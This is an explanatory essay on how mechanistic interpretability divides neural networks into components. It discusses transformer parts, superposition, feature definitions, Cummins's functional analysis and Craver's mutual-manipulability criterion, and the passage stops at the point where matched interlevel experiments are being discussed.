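# Functional analysis and the choice of grain in decomposing neural networks into components

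## What a neural network is made of, and why its parts are hard to name

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure sets, not from rules that a programmer writes. Its designers choose the layout and the training data, and training then adjusts the numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can check every step of its arithmetic without knowing why it completes "The parents" with "are", or how it gets from the name of a city to the capital of that city's state.

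Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such explanations inside the network. These explanations refer to parts of the network, called components, so a researcher has to decide how to divide the network into them. Such a division is called a decomposition. Philosophers of science offer two ways to choose the components. Functional analysis identifies them by their role in an account of what the whole can do, while causal approaches identify them by what happens when someone changes them. Both leave open how finely to divide the network, which is the problem of grain.

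### The anatomy of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, the logit, to every token that might come next. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and there is one for each position in the text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer *i* as

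rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where *r* is the stream, *a* is what the layer's attention block adds and *m* is what its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, adds. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. (A rescaling step complicates this a little.)

An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes three short lists of numbers from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of that other position's value the head adds to the stream at the first. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in that list, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the stream's length. The numbers in the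 long middle list are the activations of the MLP's neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP then combines them into a stronger signal for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change. An activation vector is the list of activations at one place in the network, such as the residual stream at the last token after the tenth layer.

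A transformer comes with several sets of ready-made parts, which differ widely in number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, but only 234 components when it counts larger units.

### One vector, many descriptions

Suppose one place in a network has two activations, and an input sets them to (3, 1). The obvious description is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). The same vector is also 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), so if we take (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the parts, we can write the state as (2, 1) without losing information. A set of directions that can describe every vector in exactly one way is called a basis. Here, any two directions that do not lie along the same line form a basis, so there are infinitely many.

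The rest of the network can compute the same result from either pair of activations. Suppose the next step multiplies the two activations by the weights 1 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. In the other description the matching weights are 3 and −1, and 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) is also 5. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) show that this holds generally. If any invertible transformation is applied to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next, the coordinates change but the model is identical. They call such a basis non-privileged, and their standard example from transformers is the residual stream.

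In the middle of an MLP, by contrast, the choice of coordinates affects the computation. ReLU, a common non-linear function, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone, so it turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1). In the alternative description, (−1, 1) becomes (0, −1), and ReLU turns that into (0, 0), which is a different state. Elhage and colleagues say that activations like these have a privileged basis. They use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis, though other researchers use it for any coordinate of any activation vector. A privileged basis makes training more likely to line up meaningful properties with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

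### Why the built-in units disappoint

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Knowing that such a neuron fired doesn't explain much, because it could have been responding to any of these things.

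In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report that larger units such as attention heads can also be polysemantic, and they consider whole layers too coarse. A single function may also be spread across many units, and some evidence suggests that language models spread a single representation over several heads or layers. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this direction may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

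Work from 2026 has strengthened the case for neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues looked for a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour, in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The behaviour was choosing a singular or plural verb to fit the subject. They held every neuron outside the chosen set at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score on this measure, called faithfulness. Circuits made of neurons from the middle of the MLP were also about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. These results are strong evidence that a behaviour can depend on few neurons, but much weaker evidence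 that each of those neurons does only one thing.

On that second point, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the units of transcoders, which are learned stand-ins for an MLP that use only a few active units at a time. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as the learned units at their highest activations, but clearly harder over the full range of activation. Very specific things also seem to have no neuron of their own. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the learned unit that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most. The phrase appeared in that text for 75.6% of the learned units and close to none of the neurons.

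### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation for why a network would mix unrelated things in one neuron. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. For now, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

Take three features, Korean text, HTTP requests and citations, and only two activations to store them in. Give each feature a direction, with the three spaced evenly around a circle:

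- Korean text: (1, 0)
- HTTP requests: (−0.5, 0.87)
- citations: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. If the input contains only Korean text, the vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them, which leaves 1, 0 and 0. So three features fit into two numbers, as long as they appear one at a time. With Korean text and an HTTP request together, the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features show up at half strength. With all three features present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is the same vector as when none is present.

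Each of the two coordinates is also polysemantic, since the first changes with all three features and the second with two. The features have definite directions, but the individual coordinates are the wrong place to look for them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce arrangements like this one. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Real activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so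 these vectors could represent a great many features with little interference.

Large-scale superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from toy models to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons does not establish that superposition is the cause.

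### Two senses of "feature"

In the example, "Korean text" and the direction (1, 0) are different things, but researchers call both of them features, which causes confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is the outside condition that it stands for. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the content and affects other internal items. Knowing what contents a model represents may not tell us whether its vehicles are single neurons or directions across many neurons, and vice versa.

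Published definitions differ on whether a "feature" is the content represented or the vehicle that carries it. Elhage and colleagues prefer a working definition that treats a feature as content: a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature solely as a vehicle, a subspace of a representation, whether or not anybody can interpret it. Barez and colleagues combine the two, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. It is clearest to use "feature" for the content and "vehicle" for the carrier.

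### The candidates

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the units that researchers use and arrange them roughly from coarse to fine. With two later additions the list looks like this:

- a whole layer, or the output of its attention block or MLP
- an attention head
- a single neuron
- a set of neurons, of which a layer with *n* neurons has 2ⁿ
- a subspace of several dimensions that need not line up with any neurons
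- a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons
- a latent, one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions)
- a non-linear structure, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week
- a parameter component, which is a piece of the weights and not of the activations

A researcher can go through the built-in units one by one, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding the useful ones requires a classifier, an autoencoder or some other learned tool. The choice of tool can affect the result.

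### Grain, size and level

Decomposing a network raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the parts are, what each part does, and how finely to divide the network. Sharkey and colleagues treat the first two as separate steps of reverse engineering, decomposition and description, with a further step to test the description. A complete list of Gemma's 239,616 neurons is a decomposition, but it explains nothing until someone works out what the neurons do. The third question is often hard to separate from the first, because switching from heads to neurons changes both the kind of part and the number of parts. With learned directions, researchers can change the number while keeping the same kind of part. Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, and describes the number of directions as a "knob" for setting the resolution of the view.

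Grain is how finely a decomposition divides the system. It is distinct from the size of the network and the physical extent of each part. One can divide an enormous model into a few dozen layers, or a tiny one into thousands of directions. A decomposition into directions can be finer than one into neurons, even if each direction draws on all 512 neurons in its layer, because the directions divide the layer's activity into more parts.

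Level of organisation is separate from how finely a layer is divided. Going down a level means explaining how a part works by the parts inside it. Williams and colleagues use the example of a nerve cell, whose firing is explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, a researcher might explain an attention head by examining the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values. Doubling the number of directions in a layer only divides the same activations more finely, because the new directions are not parts inside the old ones. Researchers can get more or fewer units out of the same network by changing this number, and Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the results.

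## Parts defined by their role in a functional analysis

A network's arithmetic allows many divisions into parts, so a researcher needs a reason to prefer one. An obvious reason is that its parts have functions, meaning roughly that each does something for the whole. Philosophers have found it hard to say what it means to have a function. Robert Cummins gave one of the most prominent answers, which applies to trained networks with little adjustment because it doesn't depend on designers or evolution.

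Older accounts, by Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, treated "the function of the heart is to circulate the blood" as an explanation of why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that it can't be one. An artificial pump also circulates blood, so the fact that an animal's blood circulates doesn't show that the animal has a heart. A part can also have a function without being necessary. A person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although the right kidney could normally manage alone. In Cummins's view, a function explains an ability of the system that contains the part. The heart's pumping explains how blood gets around the body, but not how the animal came to have a heart.

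### Laws and assembly lines

Cummins begins with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. He calls dispositions capacities when he has abilities in mind. He describes two ways to explain them.

The first way to explain a disposition is to bring it under a general law. Some objects rise by themselves when released under water, a disposition for which Cummins borrows the word "elevancy". Such an object is less dense than water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, which is greater than the object's own weight. The laws of motion then explain why it rises. This explanation, which Cummins calls subsumption, needs only one fact about the object and some laws that hold for everything, so it doesn't require dividing the object into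 parts.

The second way is analysis, and his example is an assembly line. The line can make the product because each worker or machine can do one limited task and they do these tasks in a certain order. No single worker needs to know how to make the product. Cummins calls the order of the tasks a "program", meaning any organisation that a flow chart could represent.

The two ways can be combined. A biologist explains what an organism can do by the capacities of its circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, then explains those by the capacities of organs, and continues until the remaining capacities are simple enough for general laws to explain. In a neural network, the analysis can stop at multiplication, addition and simple functions such as ReLU, which need no further explanation.

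### A function needs a capacity and an analysis

Cummins's definition uses letters for the items involved. An item *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an analytical account *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if both of these hold:

- *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*
- *A* gives an appropriate and adequate account of *s*'s capacity to ψ, and does so partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*

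For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, ψ-ing is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body, *A* is the usual physiological account, and φ-ing is pumping. For a language model, ψ-ing might be choosing "are" after "The parents". Suppose the correct account of this capacity is that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and raises the logit of the matching verb. If a neuron is active for plural subjects, and the model uses it for the second step, the neuron functions as a plural detector relative to this account of this capacity.

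Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the system. If a production line makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product and be the worker's function with respect to another. The definition also allows a part to have more than one function. Anthropic's polysemantic neuron that is active for four unrelated kinds of text can have four functions, as long as a good account of some capacity refers to each of them. But a neuron might respond very reliably to Korean text and have no function, because no correct account of anything the model does refers to it.

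A system's capacity can also break down into other capacities of the whole system. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and the whole person performs each step. In a later paper, *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"* (2000), Cummins gives the example of multiplying 27 by 32, which involves multiplying 2 by 7, adding 5 and 1, and so on. As far as anyone knows, no component of a person adds 5 and 1. He therefore distinguishes functional analysis, which breaks down a capacity, from componential analysis, which breaks down the system.

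Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies a similar distinction to neural networks and adds localisation, which means matching the operations in a functional account to physical parts. In the verb example, the whole model performs the three steps. Saying that a particular neuron carries out the second step is a further claim, which could be false even if the three steps are right.

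### The case of the throbbing heart

Cummins tests the definition on a case where it might seem to give the heart an odd function. Every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise". The system can produce this noise at different tempos because the heart can beat at different rates. All of this is presumably true, so the question is whether the definition makes producing a throbbing sound a function of the heart.

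Cummins doesn't rule it out. If a psychologist explained some mental disposition by the heart's regular thumping, he thinks it would sound quite natural to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. His complaint is that the circulatory-noise account explains very little. He proposes that the interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to three things:

- how much simpler the analysing capacities are than the capacity they explain
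- how much they differ from it in type
- how complex the organisation is that connects them

The third measure tends to rise with the other two, since a wider gap between a capacity and the capacities that explain it takes more organisation to bridge. The noise account does badly on all three. It explains a sound by other sounds, and it needs hardly any organisation because the sounds just add up. A computer is at the other extreme, since a great deal of organisation turns the capacity to store ones and zeros into the capacity to solve logic problems. There is no sharp line between the two extremes, which Cummins concedes may be "philosophically disappointing".

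It is easy to explain a transformer's output in much the same way as the circulatory noise. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can divide the final score for "are" into an amount from each block, apart from the rescaling step. These amounts are correct and may show where to look. But as an explanation of how the model chooses the verb, they resemble the list of sounds, because the only organisation they describe is addition.

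### What the measures imply for grain

The measures seem at first to favour fine divisions. If we explain a network's grammatical ability by saying that one large block "handles grammar", the block's capacity is about as sophisticated as the one we are trying to explain. Smaller parts with simpler capacities do better, and single multiplications and additions do best, because they are very simple, very unlike grammar, and connected by an organisation as complex as the network itself.

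But nobody would understand verb agreement from a list of billions of multiplications. An analysis scores higher on these measures the more its parts differ from the whole, and it doesn't score lower for being too long to follow. The measures can therefore be used to identify trivial analyses, but not to choose the best grain. Cummins observes that as the organisation explains more, the parts become less specific to the system. Every network with the same layout performs the same kinds of arithmetic, so at that grain everything distinctive about a particular model is in its weights, and those were supposed to be the starting point of the explanation.

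Two kinds of subdivision also score very differently on Cummins's measures. Suppose a researcher replaces a direction that detects city names with a hundred directions, one for each of a hundred cities. The grain is finer, but the new capacities are of the same type as the old one and only a little simpler, so the analysis gains little on the first two measures. Suppose instead that the researcher explains how the network detects city names by showing how earlier parts recognise capital letters, word endings and nearby prepositions. These capacities are of a different type, and it takes some organisation to get from them to cities. Going down a level in this way scores well on the measures, but they are much less useful for choosing between a hundred directions and a thousand in the same layer.

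### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Even at a single grain, more than one analysis can account for the same capacity. Exclusive-or, for example, takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One analysis is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The truth table shows the intermediate results of each.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | First analysis | A and not B | B and not A | Second analysis |
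|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two final columns agree in every row. Both analyses use only "and", "or" and "not", so Cummins's measures give no strong reason to prefer either.

A network can carry out either one with two neurons. Recall that ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first network has the neurons

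h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The second has the neurons

g₁ = ReLU(A − B) and g₂ = ReLU(B − A)

and its output is g₁ + g₂. Their activations are as follows.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | g₁ | g₂ | g₁ + g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
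| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

In the first network, h₁ is active when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is active only when both are, which matches the "A or B" and "A and B" of the first analysis. The second analysis doesn't fit this network, because A alone and B alone produce the same activations, (1, 0), so no later step could distinguish them. In the second network, g₁ and g₂ match "A and not B" and "B and not A". The first analysis doesn't fit this network, because the activations are (0, 0) whether A and B are both 1 or both 0, so nothing in the hidden layer could count as detecting "A and B".

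Each analysis is therefore right about only one of the two networks, and nobody could tell which one from the analysis or the four input-output pairs. The first condition of Cummins's definition, that *x* be capable of φ-ing, makes a component's function depend on facts about the particular network. The second network has no component capable of detecting "A and B", so none can have that function.

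Cummins's later paper describes a similar pair of multiplying machines. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. They give the same answers, but the second takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the first one's time depends on how many digits the multiplier has. Cummins calls such differences incidental effects and thinks they are often the best evidence for choosing between two accounts of one capacity. The exclusive-or networks also differ in this way, since the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0 when both inputs are 0.5. Such evidence isn't conclusive because, as Cummins points out, someone could build a third multiplier that uses one method but matches the other's timing.

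### Do functions come too easily?

Many philosophers think that Cummins's account assigns functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps control the flow of liquid, so it seems to have a function, which is counterintuitive. A defender of Cummins can reply that the analysis is of little interest because the dirt's capacity to block the liquid is neither much simpler than the pipe's capacity to control it nor very different in type, though critics find this reply vague.

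The philosopher Paul Davies proposes a stricter rule, under which only the parts of a hierarchically organised system have functions, and only for effects that depend on that organisation. The heartbeat makes the breastbone vibrate, but this is not a function of the heart because it contributes to no larger capacity of the circulatory system or the organism. The rule may exclude less in a transformer, because almost anything a block adds to the residual stream can alter some later result, and it would be hard to show that an effect contributes to no capacity.

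For research on networks, it seems better to accept that functions are easy to assign and to be strict about the analyses used to assign them. The claim that a neuron detects plurals in the model's procedure for choosing verbs is then stronger than the claim that it has some function, because it specifies a capacity and an account of how the model performs it, and both can be wrong.

### Functions from selection and from training

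Another objection concerns parts that don't work. Karen Neander argues that biologists still classify a heart too malformed to pump as a heart, an organ whose function is pumping. Under Cummins's definition, it lacks that function because it can't pump, and Cummins accepts this consequence. Neander prefers a selected-effects account, in which a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that kind in the past. Ron Amundson and George Lauder reply that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart by its structure and ancestry, without referring to its function.

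Cummins had also argued that selection can't explain why an organism has a part. Freshwater protozoa have a contractile vacuole, a small organ that expels excess water. Some marine protozoa have one too, though they have no excess water to expel. On his view, both kinds have the organ because their genes specify it. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and selection can only remove the organisms that do badly. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, considers this argument mistaken. What a structure does doesn't affect which mutations occur, but it does affect which ones last, so it helps explain why today's organisms have the structure. He suggests that something counts as a structure's function only if performing it in the past is part of why structures of that type can perform it now.

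This constraint also accounts for one of Cummins's examples. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still consider flight a function of their wings. McClamrock agrees, because flight helped pigeons survive in the past.

Neural networks don't ordinarily evolve by natural selection, but they do have a history of training. McClamrock notes that in learning or training, what a structure does may alter the structure of the individual that has it. Training changes each of a network's weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the error on the training data, so a neuron's contribution to the predictions at one step affects its weights at the next. Cummins's objection that selection only removes failures doesn't apply here, because training changes the network directly. One could say that a neuron's function is the effect that reduced the error during training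 and thereby helped to produce the neuron's present weights.

Such an account would let us say that a plural detector that stays inactive for an unusual plural such as "alumni" has malfunctioned, and not merely that it lacks a capacity. It would also exclude accidental by-products that never affected the error. Designers' intentions are a poor substitute for this history. They explain why a transformer has attention heads, but Rabiza points out that designers often don't anticipate the roles that develop during training.

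Training history is much less useful for finding the parts. Cummins remarks that the survival value of a structure depends on which of the organism's capacities it helps to explain, so a biologist needs a functional analysis before assigning any survival value. Similarly, a researcher can't learn that a neuron lasted because it detected plurals without already knowing that detecting plurals contributed to the model's predictions, and the finished weights contain no record of that. Training also doesn't favour any particular grain, because it adjusts individual weights according to the error of the whole network and doesn't identify neurons, heads or directions as the units it preserves.

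The encyclopedia article also describes Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that two concepts of function are legitimate, each for a different question. That view seems right for networks. We can use Cummins's concept to explain how a model selects its verbs and the historical concept to explain why the model came to contain a plural detector.

### Are functional analyses sketches of mechanisms?

The last dispute is about whether a functional analysis is a complete explanation. Many philosophers hold that explanations in biology and neuroscience describe mechanisms, which are organised parts and activities that together produce a phenomenon. Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some of the structure, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once a scientist adds what is missing.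 On this view, the three steps of verb agreement are a promising start, but the explanation is unfinished until someone identifies the components that carry them out.

Piccinini and Craver argue against the position that psychologists can explain the mind without waiting for neuroscience. Sergio Daniel Barberis separates two claims in this position. Distinctness is the claim that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are different kinds of explanation, and autonomy is the claim that each is independent of the other. Autonomy implies distinctness, so Piccinini and Craver attack distinctness in order to refute both.

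In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), Daniel Weiskopf defends the view that an analysis can explain without mentioning components. He reconstructs the mechanist's argument against this view as follows: such an analysis either redescribes the phenomenon or describes only how the system might work, and neither is an explanation. Weiskopf replies that the difference between how a system might work and how it does work is a matter of evidence, and that the evidence need not be about components. Suppose we analyse a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. We can test the child for each of these separately, and we may find that the child does division some other way. Because the analysis can fail such a test, it is more than a redescription.

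Weiskopf also objects to the word "sketch" because it covers two different shortcomings, being coarse and being incorrect. We can describe the hippocampus as three regions or as a much larger number of cell types, layers and connections. The first description has less detail, but it isn't false. A model that includes parts the system doesn't have is false, however detailed it is. In a later paper, *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models*, he adds that psychological and neuroscientific models come from different theoretical frameworks and are tested by different experiments, which makes them hard to combine. More recently, *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* suggests that the disagreement may really be about tasks. If what makes something a task doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, then analysing a task is different from describing a mechanism.

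Weiskopf has the stronger argument about explanation in general, since his example of the child is hard to dismiss. But he allows that a well-supported model may contain elements that match no part of the system. Such a model may be true without helping anyone decide what the parts of a network are. Cummins is also closer to the mechanists than one might expect. He holds that a functional analysis must eventually end in capacities that we can explain by examining the system itself, and that otherwise we have no reason to think we have found how this particular system does the task. He recognizes that this is demanding for neural networks, because people can train a network to do a task they don't know how to do themselves, and may have little idea afterwards how the network does it.

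The exclusive-or networks show why it matters to distinguish a coarse analysis from an incorrect one. For the first network, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" is a sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense, and identifying h₁ and h₂ completes it. For the second network, the same formula predicts the right output for all four inputs but does not describe how the network computes it, and adding detail cannot fix that. With two neurons, a table of activations is enough to tell whether the formula is incomplete or wrong. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, many of them active at the same time for unrelated reasons, a researcher needs another way to establish constitutive relevance, which a part has to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism for it.

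## Parts defined by what happens when they are changed

Biologists often learn whether a part belongs to a mechanism by interfering with the part. If a worm no longer backs away from a touch after someone destroys one of its nerve cells, that cell was probably involved in backing away. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver turned this practice into a criterion for constitutive relevance. The criterion depends on what happens to the whole when someone changes the part, and to the part when someone changes the whole, whereas Cummins's definition of a function depends on a good analysis of what the whole can do.

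Craver calls his criterion mutual manipulability. Suppose that a system S does something, and that an item X does something too. Three conditions are together enough to establish that X's activity is a component of the mechanism for what S does:

1. X is a part of S.
2. Some change to what X does changes what S does.
3. Some change to what S does changes what X does.

Both changes must be possible under the conditions that the explanation is about.

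### Touching a worm on the head

The roundworm *C. elegans* moves backwards when something touches its head. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use this reflex to illustrate three kinds of experiment on a part such as ALML:

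- **Inhibiting the part:** disable ALML, touch the head, and see whether the worm still backs up.
- **Stimulating the part:** deliver current to ALML, and see whether the worm backs up.
- **Activating the whole:** touch the head, and record from ALML while the worm backs up.

Inhibiting or stimulating a part is a bottom-up experiment, because the researcher changes the part and observes the whole. Activating the whole is a top-down experiment. Craver's second condition calls for bottom-up experiments and his third for top-down ones.

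He wants both because many things inside an organism vary with its behaviour, or are necessary for it, without belonging to the mechanism. When someone performs a mental task, for example, blood flow in the brain increases. But Craver points out that preventing the increase would not prevent the person from doing the task, so he classes it as a by-product. A person whose heart has stopped can't complete a word from its first few letters, but completing words has no comparable effect on the heart, so Craver counts the heartbeat as a background condition.

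His stated rule is more cautious than these examples suggest. He counts a part as irrelevant only if both kinds of experiment fail, and he leaves open the cases where only one fails.

| Does changing the part change the whole? | Does changing the whole change the part? | Verdict under the stated rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Component | ALML, when the worm backs up |
| Yes | No | Undecided | Heartbeat, during word completion |
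| No | Yes | Undecided | Blood flow, during a mental task |
| No | No | Not a component | Toenail growth, during a mental task |

When Craver excludes blood flow because a single experiment would fail, he goes further than his own rule allows. Critics have emphasized this.

### Why nobody can change only the whole

The more damaging objection concerns the third condition. Craver takes his idea of an intervention from James Woodward, who holds that one thing causes another if we can change the second by intervening on the first. An ideal intervention on the first must not affect the second by any other route. Suppose a gardener tests a fertiliser by dissolving it in water and pouring it on dry tomato plants. The plants may grow because of the water, so their growth doesn't show that the fertiliser works.

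Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to change one of its components. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when something touches it. During the movement certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The argument has four premises:

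1. The behaviour of a whole can't change unless the behaviour of at least one of its components changes.
2. A whole and its components don't cause each other to do anything.
3. An ideal intervention on the whole can affect a component only by way of the whole.
4. Something is a component only if an ideal intervention on the whole could change it.

Philosophers call the first premise supervenience. The second rests on the idea that causes and effects must be separate things. David Lewis observed that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to say its first half, because the first half is part of the sentence.

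Now suppose someone touches a mimosa and its leaves move. By premise 1, the touch has also changed something in the plant's cells. There are three ways this could happen:

- touch → leaf movement → cells
- touch → cells → leaf movement
- touch → leaf movement, and separately touch → cells

Premise 2 excludes both of the single chains, because each contains a causal step between the leaf movement and the cells that make it up. This leaves only the separate routes, where the touch affects the cells without going through the leaf movement, so by premise 3 it isn't an ideal intervention. The same is true of anything else that could make the leaves move, so by premise 4 the cells are not components of the mechanism. The same argument works for any other mechanism, so no mechanism has any components.

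The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. Bert Leuridan rejects premise 2 and treats constitutive relevance as causation in both directions. His view implies instantaneous causal loops between every whole and its components, which most philosophers of mechanism don't accept. Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also affect the things it supervenes on. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that under the relaxed definition, mutual manipulability makes a whole and its parts causes of each other, which contradicts premise 2 again.

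One could also reject premise 4 because Craver offered his conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite their 2017 argument that this doesn't help. If the conditions are necessary, the absurd conclusion follows, and if they are only sufficient, they are empty because nothing can ever satisfy them. This problem doesn't affect the bottom-up half of the criterion, since a researcher can change a cell without first changing the whole plant.

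Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, traces the difficulty to three of Craver's claims: that experiments across levels establish constitutive relevance, that these experiments are interventions, and that a mechanism and its components don't cause each other. She found no existing account consistent with all three.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts. Their reply is that experimenters don't do this anyway. A biologist who touches a worm's head intervenes on the input to a process, and the process has an output some moments later:

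touch on the head → … → ALML fires → … → the worm backs up

The touch, the firing and the movement are separate events, so there is nothing odd about one causing another. Craver and colleagues restate the criterion in these terms and call it matched interlevel experiments. Four results are together sufficient to show that a part's activity is constitutively relevant:

- If a researcher supplies the input but inhibits the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
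- If a researcher stimulates the part's activity directly, the output occurs.
- If a researcher supplies the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs too.
- The activity in the inhibiting and stimulating experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the recording, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

The last condition is new. Suppose ALML fires in rhythmic bursts when a hair touches the worm's head, and a researcher then makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. We could call the neuron "activated" both times, but the worm may never use steady firing when it responds to a touch. Amounts can also fail to match. Brushing the head makes ALML fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill the neuron, but brushing the head cannot kill it. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of a match.

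They also say these experiments are evidence that a component lies causally between the input and the output, meaning that the input affects the output at least partly by affecting the component. Statisticians call this mediation.

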